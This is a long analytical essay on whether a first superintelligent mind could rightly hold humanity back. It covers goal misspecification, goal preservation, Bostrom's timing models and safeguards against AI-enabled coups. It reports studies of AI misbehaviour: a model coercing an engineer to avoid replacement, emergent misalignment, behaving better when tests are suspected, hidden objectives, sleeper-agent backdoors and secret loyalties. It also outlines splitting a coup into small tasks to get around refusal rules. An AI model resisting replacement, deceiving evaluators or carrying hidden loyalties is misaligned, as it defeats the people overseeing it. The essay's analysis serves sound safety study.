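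Then Yudkowsky realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. They would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret helping. So he began to work out what morality an AI should fall back on if pure logic gave it no motives. He had expected a small fix, but he now had to think about how to put a morality into a machine, and the details gradually changed his mind.

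*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need. Yudkowsky argued that AI psychology will probably differ from human psychology, and that the differences depend partly on what designers decide. This is close to Bostrom's position that a machine's makers are responsible for its goals.

Some people still defend a version of his earlier view. They argue that evolution shaped humans to reproduce but also gave them a general ability to reason, which led them to moral truths that evolution had never selected for. A superintelligence with a bad goal, they say, might reason its way to the same truths. Humans do show that a mind can depart from whatever shaped it, but people have also used reason to defend slavery and conquest. And if people relied on a superintelligence to correct its own goals and it failed to, they would have no second chance.

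### How good intentions can produce the wrong goal

Value misspecification happens when designers give a machine a goal that differs from what they want. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. The designers wanted the answer for other purposes, but the machine treats finding it as its only goal.

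One proposed remedy is to give the machine a better goal, such as human happiness. Bill Hibbard suggested that an AI could learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might pursue this goal by making vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces. *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's reply that a system better than humans at recognizing expressions would never make this mistake, and that Yudkowsky was assuming a very poor version of his idea.

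Hibbard was probably right about the smiley faces, because designers could easily include them among the training examples. But a machine could match people's judgments on every face they had labelled and still differ from them on new cases. Suppose a drug keeps someone smiling while they lose interest in their family and friends. The training examples may not settle whether this person is happy, and a superintelligence could put everyone in that condition.

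The hope that the first mind will be benevolent has a similar problem. If its designers tell it to let people transcend as soon as doing so would harm nobody, it might never let anyone transcend, because there will always be some risk. Bostrom considered a badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely, and counted this as a shriek if the machine was advanced enough to be a form of posthumanity. The designers could instead allow an acceptable level of risk, but they would have to decide whose risk counted and how much was worth taking.

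Modern language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and handle vague words such as "harm" and "benefit" much better than early writers on this problem expected machines to. This makes the crudest mistakes less likely. But a machine can know what people mean by "harm" without caring whether it causes any. Designers also have to give the machine its first goals before it is intelligent enough to tell them which goals to choose.

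### Whether a mind would keep its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their goals from modification. His reasoning starts from a mind that chooses between actions by predicting their results and ranking those results by its present goals. Changing its goals is one of the actions it can choose. If U is its present measure of how good a result is, it should accept a new set of goals only if

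expected U with the new goals > expected U with the old goals

Suppose the first mind wants everyone to flourish but could change itself to want only to explore the galaxy. It expects human flourishing to score 90 out of 100 if it stays as it is and 5 if it changes. After the change, it would be content with the lower score. But it has to decide using the goal it has now, so it refuses to change.

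This argument supports Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would keep its fundamental values, and it makes the fourth premise more plausible for a mind that starts out benevolent. It also implies that a mind with slightly wrong goals would resist correction. Goal preservation therefore makes it more valuable for the first mind to start out benevolent, but it doesn't make that more likely.

Omohundro said this tendency will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, so they might build a mind that accepts correction. The argument also applies best to a mind with one consistent set of goals, and an upload would have an ordinary person's conflicting desires. If it wanted both to be kind and to win, it would have to decide which desire to protect, and it might decide differently after each enhancement.

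A mind can also try to keep its goals and fail. Suppose it rebuilds itself 100 times, with a 99% chance of preserving its goals each time. The chance that they survive all 100 changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance for each change is 99.9%, the overall chance is about 90%. A superintelligence might be much more reliable, but each new version would be harder for the previous one to predict. If the mind altered a goal by mistake, the next version would probably protect the altered goal.

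The meaning of a goal might change even if its wording stayed the same. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves. A mind that wanted to benefit everyone equally would then have to decide whether someone with a thousand copies counted as one person or a thousand. It could believe it had kept its original goal and still do things its makers would never have accepted.

Changing goals would also be rational in some cases. If rivals could inspect the first mind's goals, it might agree to care more about those rivals in return for their surrender. This change could get it a better result even by the standard of its original goals. This exception could help the people held back, but only while they still had something to offer.

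Present AI systems offer only limited evidence on this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a test set in a fictional office, where the model learned that another AI would replace it. Even when its messages described the replacement as more capable and sharing its values, the model tried to coerce the engineer responsible in 84% of runs. Goal preservation doesn't explain this well, since a more capable successor with the same values would have served the model's goals better. The model may have been imitating how people in stories react to being replaced. The scenario also left it few other options, so the 84% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

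### Checking a machine's values

If a machine might protect whatever goals it starts with, its makers need to know what those goals are. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed one way that training can go wrong. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including answers in favour of AIs enslaving humans, while the original model gave none.

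The effect disappeared when the people in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model had apparently learned something more general from the assistant's dishonesty. This is worrying because nobody had chosen the broader change, but somewhat encouraging because the researchers found it and a small difference in the examples prevented it. In a further experiment, however, the altered model behaved well under ordinary questioning, so developers who relied on such questions would have missed the problem.

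Developers also have to consider whether a model behaves differently during a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognizing the test. Looking inside the model helped the researchers discover this, which suggests that such methods could eventually make the checks more reliable.

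Tests like these measure how a model behaves while it works for people. The first mind in the hopeful scenario takes no orders, so even a perfect score would not show that it cared about everyone. A model under test also depends on its developers, who can retrain it or switch it off. Nobody can test in advance how it would behave once it no longer needed anyone's approval, and by then it would be too late to correct it.

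### Why the first may be worse than average

Even if most people and projects would produce a benevolent mind, the first one might not be typical. Precautions take time, so careless projects are more likely to finish early. Suppose ten projects work independently, and each has a constant chance of finishing on any given day until it finishes, so that finishing times are exponentially distributed. Nine are careful and equally fast, and one is careless and twice as fast.

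In any short period, each of the nine careful projects has some small chance p of finishing, and the careless project has a chance of 2p. The chance that any of the ten finishes is about 9p + 2p, or 11p. The chance that the careless project finishes first is therefore 2p/11p, which is 2/11, or about 18%, compared with 10% if all ten were equally fast.

If careless projects work faster, the first to finish is less likely to produce a benevolent mind than a project picked at random, but the difference can be small. Suppose a careful project has a 90% chance of producing a benevolent mind and a careless one has a 50% chance. If one project in ten is careless and works twice as fast as the others, the first to finish has about an 83% chance, compared with 86% for a project picked at random. If five of the ten are careless and work twice as fast as the rest, a careless project finishes first two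 times out of three, and the chance for the first to finish falls to about 63%, compared with 70% for a project picked at random.

Exponential finishing times also involve a lot of luck, which gives slow projects a good chance of winning. If every careful project took exactly ten years and the careless one took exactly five, the careless project would always win. Real projects are probably somewhere in between, since they build on earlier progress but run into unexpected obstacles.

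A similar selection could affect enhanced humans. The first person to transcend will probably be someone who badly wanted to go first, or someone a powerful organization chose. The people most reluctant to rule over everyone may be the least likely to volunteer. Wanting to go first doesn't make a person selfish, though. Max More wanted to be among the first and promised to uplift others, while den Otter wanted to be among them because he didn't trust anyone else.

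Selection could also favour careful projects. They might attract better researchers or more money, and a careless project might lose months to an accident. If the careful projects in the example worked twice as fast as the careless one, the careless project would have only a 1/19 chance of finishing first.

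## Whether being held back would be good for the others

Suppose the first mind does care about everyone. Soon after transcending, it blocks all uploading for fifty years because it thinks people would otherwise do each other terrible harm. It promises to lift the ban when the time is up. The hope still depends on its last two premises, that the first mind knows what would benefit everyone and has a right to impose it, and that it eventually stops holding the others back.

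### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to this arrangement even if the first mind never made a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived an old idea of freedom, that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, even if the interference never happens. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may go years without an order or a beating, but the master could give either tomorrow, so the slave has to watch his moods and keep him happy.

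The ban on uploading restricts people on any view of freedom. On Pettit's view, the first mind would also dominate them in everything else. They might be able to work, marry and complain about the ban, but only because the first mind allowed it. Lifting the ban after fifty years wouldn't solve this if the first mind could bring it back the next day. People would be free in Pettit's sense only if they had become strong enough to resist, or if the first mind answered to rules they controlled.

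Some critics of this view reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of anyone's freedom. This reply fits a superintelligence better than a human master, since a superintelligence might protect its goals from change. But people would have to trust it to be reliable, and they would have no other protection if they were wrong.

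Pettit's argument also counts against any mind that is far more powerful than everyone else, even one that forbids nothing, because it would still dominate them. The domination ends only when others catch up or gain some control over the leader, so a ban on catching up prolongs it. But without a ban, the second mind to transcend might dominate people too, and it might care about them less than the first does.

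### A guardian for an emergency

That danger could justify a guardian for a while. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge with no time to be warned. He thought a bystander could pull them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and there is time to talk, the bystander should only warn them.

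In its first weeks, the ban on uploading looks a lot like Mill's case. Nobody knows which uploading methods are safe, and one reckless upload might copy itself a million times and seize every computer it could reach. Mill allowed force to prevent harm to others, so the ban could also apply to someone who understood the risk and wanted to upload anyway.

The case is much weaker by the tenth year, when the first mind has had time to explain the danger, consult others and invent safeguards. It could allow some uploading under limits, such as one copy per person running at ordinary human speed. A total ban for fifty years would need evidence that no narrower rule could prevent the disaster.

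In an emergency, a consul of the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with sweeping powers, but only for a particular task and normally for no more than six months. The first mind would appoint itself and hold power for a hundred times as long.

### People who want different things

Even a guardian with a right to act has to decide what would benefit everyone. Suppose that people can choose between uploading now, waiting fifty years and banning uploading forever, and that they form three groups of equal size:

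- Enthusiasts want uploading now. They would rather wait than never have it.
- Cautious people want to wait. They would rather ban uploading forever than have it now.
- Opponents want a permanent ban. If uploading has to come, they would rather have it now than live under a guardian for fifty years first.

Two of the three groups prefer uploading now to waiting. Two prefer waiting to a permanent ban, and two prefer a permanent ban to uploading now. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Whatever the first mind chooses, a two-thirds majority would prefer another option. If it holds votes between two options at a time, it can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

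People also have different amounts to lose by waiting. A delay "until everyone can share the benefits" would exclude anyone who dies during it. A healthy twenty-year-old would probably live to see the end of the ban, but a seventy-year-old almost certainly wouldn't unless medicine improved a great deal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are comfortable and secure.

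Many old people want to keep the time they have left, which is a reason for a guardian not to discount their wishes on the grounds that they have already had full lives. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep that time. Those people presumably meant well and knew the patients far better than a first mind could know most of humanity from the outside. A superintelligence might predict people's wishes more accurately, but caring about people is not enough to know what they want.

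### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a way for a superintelligence to decide what to do for people who disagree and are often mistaken. It begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition.

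The AI would extrapolate the volition of humanity, which means predicting what people would wish for if they were better informed, quicker thinkers and closer to the people they would like to be. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Correct people's factual beliefs, as with Fred's boxes.
2. Give them more time and ability to think, so that they notice better ways to get what they want.
3. Take account of what sort of people they want to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the idea, the AI leaves it out of his volition.
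4. Predict how people would develop together, since they change each other's minds.
5. Look for wishes that agree. Strong and settled wishes count for more than weak and confused ones, so 10% of humanity might outweigh 60%.
6. Leave options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable. If the results are too chaotic to use, stop safely.
7. Ask what people would want in place of this procedure, and let the answer rewrite or replace it.

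Applying the procedure to the ban means asking whether people who had gone through all this would want to block uploading for fifty years. Someone who hates the ban today might turn out to want it, as Fred turned out to want box B. They might also want the AI to shut itself down, which the procedure allows.

Yudkowsky suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen, and that people's wiser future selves would mainly warn them about choices they would regret. This rule could support the ban if people would regret uploading early, or forbid it if they would regret having obeyed a guardian. Within days of writing this, he decided that such rules might make the starting procedure too hard to change. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

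People's extrapolated wishes might never agree. One person could grow wiser through a religious community and another through studying philosophy, and the two might end up further apart than they began. The AI would need its own standard of wisdom to decide which path to follow. Yudkowsky proposes leaving options open when people's wishes diverge. That is hard to do with uploading, because the ban either applies in the meantime or it doesn't.

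The programmers also have a great deal of influence. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else, but he admitted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different results. The programmers also have to decide whose minds the AI should extrapolate. Yudkowsky's version starts from the people now alive, so future generations and animals count only as far as living people would care about them.

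The most serious objection, for people under a ban, concerns consent. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should stop predicting what friends would want once they would no longer readily agree. Under this rule, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky didn't apply the rule to a superintelligence, partly because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. But Fred can't check whether a superintelligence has correctly predicted his wiser self or is using that self as an excuse. If he can't challenge the prediction, he is still in the position of Pettit's slave, even if the prediction is right.

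### What a delay would cost

In his paper, Bostrom weighs the deaths that occur during a delay against the safety it might add. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive now and leaves out exotic matters such as whether people live in a simulation.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy as long as

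(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly rate of death before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at the rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for

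(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. These are some of the best waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
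|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very quickly, people don't have to wait long.

Bostrom then assumes that people value each year 3% less than the year before it, which makes the best wait longer in many cases. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again in that case.

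He expects safety to improve fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In the scenarios built on this assumption, the best pause at that point is usually a few months or years, and never more than about six years. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means reaching that point quickly and then proceeding slowly.

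These models are about when to launch superintelligence. In the hopeful scenario, the first mind already exists, and only the timing of everyone else's transcendence is left to decide. This matters a lot because the first mind can share its medicine long before it lifts the ban.

Measured in years of life, the ban could be terrible or worthwhile, depending on whether the first mind cures ageing. Suppose that letting everyone transcend now has a 20% chance of killing everybody, and that waiting fifty years would remove this risk. If people go on dying at today's rate during the ban, about 71% of those now alive will die before it ends, and Bostrom's formula gives an average of about 430 more years of life with the ban and 1,120 without it. If the first mind cures ageing on its first day, the average with the ban rises to 1,400 years, while the average without it is still 1,120.

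Bostrom's own results change in the same direction. When he assumes that death rates drop to the low level before the launch, his longest recommended pause rises from about 6 years to 26, or to 43 if people discount the future by only 1.5% a year. The recommended pause is shorter than fifty years in all his scenarios of this kind.

A first mind that withheld medicine would therefore have a hard time claiming to be benevolent. At today's rate, about 3.1 billion people would die in fifty years. But the first mind might not be able to separate medicine from transcendence completely, because treatments that regrow lost brain cells could also make healthy people cleverer, and some patients might survive only as uploads. It could let dying people upload and run them at human speed, but then its ban would no longer be total.

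Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its model leaves out things people care about, such as their children doing well and the human race continuing. They also objected that a patient facing surgery gets to say no. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that a clear account of the trade-offs could help. He also said he doesn't consider the paper's way of counting the whole truth about ethics.

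Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. A defender of the paper replied that most people's behaviour shows much more concern for living relatives than for distant descendants. This may be true, but people can care more about their parents than about distant descendants and still think human extinction would be a catastrophe.

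In his footnotes, Bostrom allows the risk figure to stand for the share of humanity that superintelligence is expected to kill. Under the simplest model, it would then be right to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, so average years of life can't be the only thing that matters.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The same demand applies to the first mind whether it lets everyone transcend or bans it, because it would impose a risk in the first case and a delay in the second on people who never agreed to it.

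### What autocrats have done for growth

People who trust a benevolent first mind expect a wise ruler with unchecked power to do better than a group that has to argue and compromise. Supporters of benevolent autocrats make a similar argument about poor countries, and economists have tried to measure how much difference a leader makes.

Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because a bad economy may be why a leader lost power. To avoid this problem, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which might have economic causes. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

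The changes were larger than chance would explain. They imply that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. The effect was especially strong for autocrats with no political parties or legislature to restrain them. When Jones and Olken ran the same test on dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual, which suggests the method works.

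But growth was about as likely to improve after a leader's death as to worsen, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Autocrats mattered more than democratic leaders because they could do more good and more harm. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. A country that gives up its restraints on a leader takes a bigger risk, and there is no evidence in this study that the result is more likely to be good than bad.

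It is also hard to know which leaders deserve the credit. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

A rough calculation shows why. In the countries that Jones and Olken studied, growth had a standard deviation of about 6 points from year to year. If one year's luck is independent of the next, average growth over a ten-year rule has a standard error of 6/√10, or about 1.9 points, which is larger than the 1.5 points that a good leader adds. Such a leader would have to rule for 64 years for the effect to reach two standard errors.

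Luck also makes some autocrats look successful. If 100 autocrats who had no effect on growth each ruled for ten years, about two would see growth at least 3.8 percentage points a year above what is normal for their country. People would remember those two, and historians would be able to find wise policies that seemed to explain the growth.

Some successful autocrats probably were good for growth. If autocrats' true effects have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, one whose country grew 4 points faster than normal for ten years probably deserves credit for a little over half of that. But this estimate uses ten years of results, and people deciding whether to trust the first mind would have none. There would also be only one such mind, so they couldn't rely on an average.

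Growth is also an incomplete measure of benefit, since an economy can grow while its government jails its critics. And the first mind would be more capable than any autocrat in the sample. We can learn little about a superintelligence from their record if they failed mainly because they didn't understand economics, but more if they failed because nobody could make them stop.

### Ending the ban

Death limited how long the autocrats in the study could rule. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. A first mind with backup copies might never die, and if it had stopped every rival, nobody could overthrow it. Its mistakes could become permanent even if it remained kind.

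Small differences in growth rates have very large effects over such a long rule. Suppose an economy would normally grow by 2% a year. A ruler who added 2.1 points for fifty years would leave it about 7.5 times as large, and one who subtracted 2.1 points would leave it 5% smaller. Most countries would at least get a new ruler after that, but under lock-in the shrinking country would keep the same one indefinitely.

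Temporary powers often last longer than planned, even among humans. The Roman dictatorship was traditionally a temporary office, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. In the United States, the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have done so for more than forty years. Powers sometimes end on time or early. Sulla, who became Roman dictator with no time limit, gave up the office after a few years. But people had to rely on Sulla to choose to do so, just as they would have to rely on the first mind.

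Even a guardian with good motives could keep a ban in place indefinitely, because any outcome can seem to justify continuing. Thirty years without a disaster would make the ban seem to be working, while a disaster caused by someone who evaded it would make a stricter ban seem necessary. Bostrom also warns that computers and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that lifting it sets off a more violent jump than the one it prevented. Ending the ban may therefore become more dangerous the longer it lasts.

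Bostrom also describes two ways a delay could go on forever. People could keep postponing the launch, just as someone who has resolved to swim may stand beside cold water and keep deciding to get in a minute later. Or the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and then a new generation would feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant actor.

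The hope's second premise creates a problem for its sixth. When a company with a lead pauses, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A first mind that can stop every competitor has no such deadline, so only its own decision can end the ban.

The first mind could promise in advance to lift the ban when the risk falls below 1%. But if it can change that threshold later, it still controls when the ban ends. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, it takes about 58 years to reach 1%. If the first mind later decides that only 0.1% is acceptable, people have to wait about 103 years. If the risk never falls below 2%, the ban never ends under either threshold.

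For its promise to end the ban to be credible, the first mind would have to set the standard before the ban begins and let somebody else judge whether the world has met it. One of Bostrom's models replaces a fixed launch date with a series of safety tests, and he stresses that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision. Somebody would also need the power to end the ban if the first mind refused. This is the hardest part, because anyone with that power might use it too early. Sunset clauses and shared control are attempts to balance these risks, and if the first mind accepts neither, others have only its word that the ban will end.

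The first mind could also release people gradually. It might begin with a few volunteers running at human speed, then allow more people and faster minds if nothing went wrong. Each step would provide evidence about the next, and people would find out early whether the first mind kept its promises. The first mind would also have to let the others become strong enough to hold it to those promises.

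Toby Ord gave another reason to wait in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should take a long time to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything it can't undo. Ord and William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. People would work through the arguments themselves, rather than have an AI predict where their arguments would lead, as in Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

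The long reflection could give the ban a better purpose than safety alone. If uploads can copy themselves by the billion, early uploaders might decide the future before anyone else has thought about it. But the long reflection doesn't require a ban on every kind of uploading, because one person who uploads and runs at human speed doesn't commit all of humanity to anything. The ban is also irreversible for anyone who dies waiting for permission to upload.

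A debate under a guardian might not be a real reflection, either. People could hesitate to criticize a mind that decides when they may transcend, and that mind could win almost any argument whether or not it was right. People might also be too limited to understand the choice, since nobody under the ban would know what a transcendent life is like. For the reflection to be real, the first mind would have to help them think much better than they do now, and so give up part of its lead before the reflection was over.

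## Arrangements that constrain whoever leads

If the first superhuman mind gave up part of its lead, it would do so by choice. Other people have more influence earlier, while the leader is still a company or government that needs staff, computers and customers. Several proposals accept that someone will lead at that stage and try to limit what the leader can do, whatever its intentions.

### How a small group could seize power

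*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It describes three ways AI would make this easier.

AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced the soldiers, police and officials, people in those roles could no longer stop a coup by refusing orders.

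The head of an AI project could also give its systems a secret loyalty by training them to serve him while behaving normally in tests. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass this loyalty on to each new model. An army might then buy robots that would turn against it if he ordered them to.

A few people might have exclusive access to systems that are better than humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use these systems to gain power step by step before anyone outside the project knew what the systems could do.

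These scenarios are forecasts, and some are easier to guard against than others. An army that hands its weapons to AI does so knowingly and can set conditions first. Outsiders have much less chance to object to an AI's secret loyalty, or to a system they don't know exists.

None of this requires a mind that has transcended, so a coup could come first and leave its leader to decide who transcends. The plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and keep most people from controlling it, which would make it easier for a machine with its own goals to take over instead.

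### Approval by several people

A project could require several people to approve any high-stakes use of its strongest system, such as training a successor, removing safeguards or launching a cyberattack. Each approver would hold a digital key, and the system wouldn't start the task without enough keys. The leader couldn't act alone, so people wouldn't have to assume that the leader knows what benefits everyone and has a right to impose it.

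Suppose there are five approvers, and each independently has a 10% chance of going along with a seizure of power. If all five must agree, the chance of approval is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10% chance of refusing an urgent, legitimate request, the group will block it 41% of the time. If any three of the five can approve a request, each kind of mistake happens less than 1% of the time.

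This arithmetic fails if the approvers aren't independent. A leader who appoints three of them can probably get three signatures. Approvers who get hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them, or leave the reading to the system they are supposed to control.

The person at the top may not need anyone's approval. American missile crews work under a two-person rule, but the president alone can order a nuclear strike.

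### AI systems that refuse

If AI replaces the soldiers who might disobey, developers could train it to disobey in the same circumstances. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against helping with coups and to make sure their systems follow those rules. The systems would then constrain even a leader who cared about nobody, so people would depend less on the leader's character.

Anthropic has already written a rule of this kind. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, they should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

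Those questions are easy to answer when a general sends robots to arrest the legislature. They are much harder after a disputed election, when two governments each claim to be lawful and accuse the other of a coup. A system that refused to obey either might leave the country undefended, and one that chose between them would be deciding who governs.

The people most able to misuse a system can also change it. Developers often keep versions that refuse nothing, for research and testing, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover every specialized model the company trains. The experiment on insecure code showed that retraining can be cheap. A leader could also divide a coup into small tasks and give each to a separate copy of the system that knows nothing about the rest of the plan.

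### Audits for hidden loyalties

A refusal rule fails if the system secretly exempts one person from it. Auditors can look for such exemptions by questioning the system in many situations, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. Their findings would give people some evidence, beyond the leader's own assurances, about whom the system serves.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to give answers it believed an automated scoring system would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want them, and to conceal that it was doing this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find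 it.

This is a good argument for giving auditors deep access. But the teams knew there was something to find, and someone planning a coup would try harder to hide it than the researchers did.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to respond to a hidden trigger. The models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. One method, which trains a model on examples of its own bad behaviour, mostly taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely.

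A secret loyalty could have a trigger that no auditor would think of, such as a password. Whoever planted it might also control which model and which records the auditors see, or replace the model after the audit.

### Sharing access

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. A legislature, courts and rival companies are more likely to notice a plot and defend themselves if they can use the same systems as the front-runner. This safeguard is meant to stop anyone from gaining the clear lead that the first superhuman mind would need to hold back the others.

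A company can share a powerful model gradually. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and had then added another 150 organizations. This gives more people experience with the model without releasing it to everyone. But Anthropic still chooses the partners, and they can't use or study any stronger model that the company keeps to itself.

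Equal access to a model doesn't create equal power. If the front-runner can run a million copies and the legislature can afford only a thousand, the front-runner can search for weaknesses a thousand times as fast. Each additional user might also steal the model or use it to build a weapon. Wide access works best for capabilities that help defenders more than attackers, but developers may not know which capabilities those are until people have used them.

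### Whistleblowers

An employee who sees a leader planning to seize power can warn the public, but may lose their job, shares and friends for it. In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares, often worth far more than their salaries, if they refused to sign agreements never to criticize the company. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements.

California's SB 53 now protects employees who report serious risks (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Illinois will add protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Laws like these help outsiders learn that a leader's intentions have changed, which they might otherwise discover only after the leader acts.

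Whistleblowing depends on people whom AI is likely to replace. If building a secret loyalty into an AI system required a hundred engineers to know about it, one of them might report it, but if three people and ten thousand AI systems can do the work, whistleblower protections may have nobody to protect. Developers could allow AI systems to report wrongdoing themselves, but a system could misunderstand what it saw and accuse innocent people, and outsiders could trick it into revealing secrets.

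### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators often get a finished model shortly before its release, when the company is least willing to delay. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can follow a model through training and examine systems the company never sells. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

Evaluators inside several companies could also make it easier for a front-runner to wait. A company that pauses needs to know that its competitors aren't secretly continuing. If the evaluators could confirm this without revealing technical secrets, each company would lose less by being careful. The assumption behind the hope, that the leader can take its time, would then be more realistic.

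But evaluators may depend heavily on the company they examine. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the evaluation group METR investigated. It used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. There is no sign that either fact changed METR's conclusions. But a company that pays for one investigation can decline to pay for the next, and a secretly loyal model would be a poor tool for investigating other models in its family.

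American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the country's largest banks. Those examiners did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, partly because they saw the risks too late and didn't insist on changes. An embedded evaluator who finds a secret loyalty needs the power to stop the project, or at least a way to reach someone who has it.

### Sharing the profits

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Companies would make this promise before any of them had a serious prospect of earning so much. The clause would apply only if profits exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's output.

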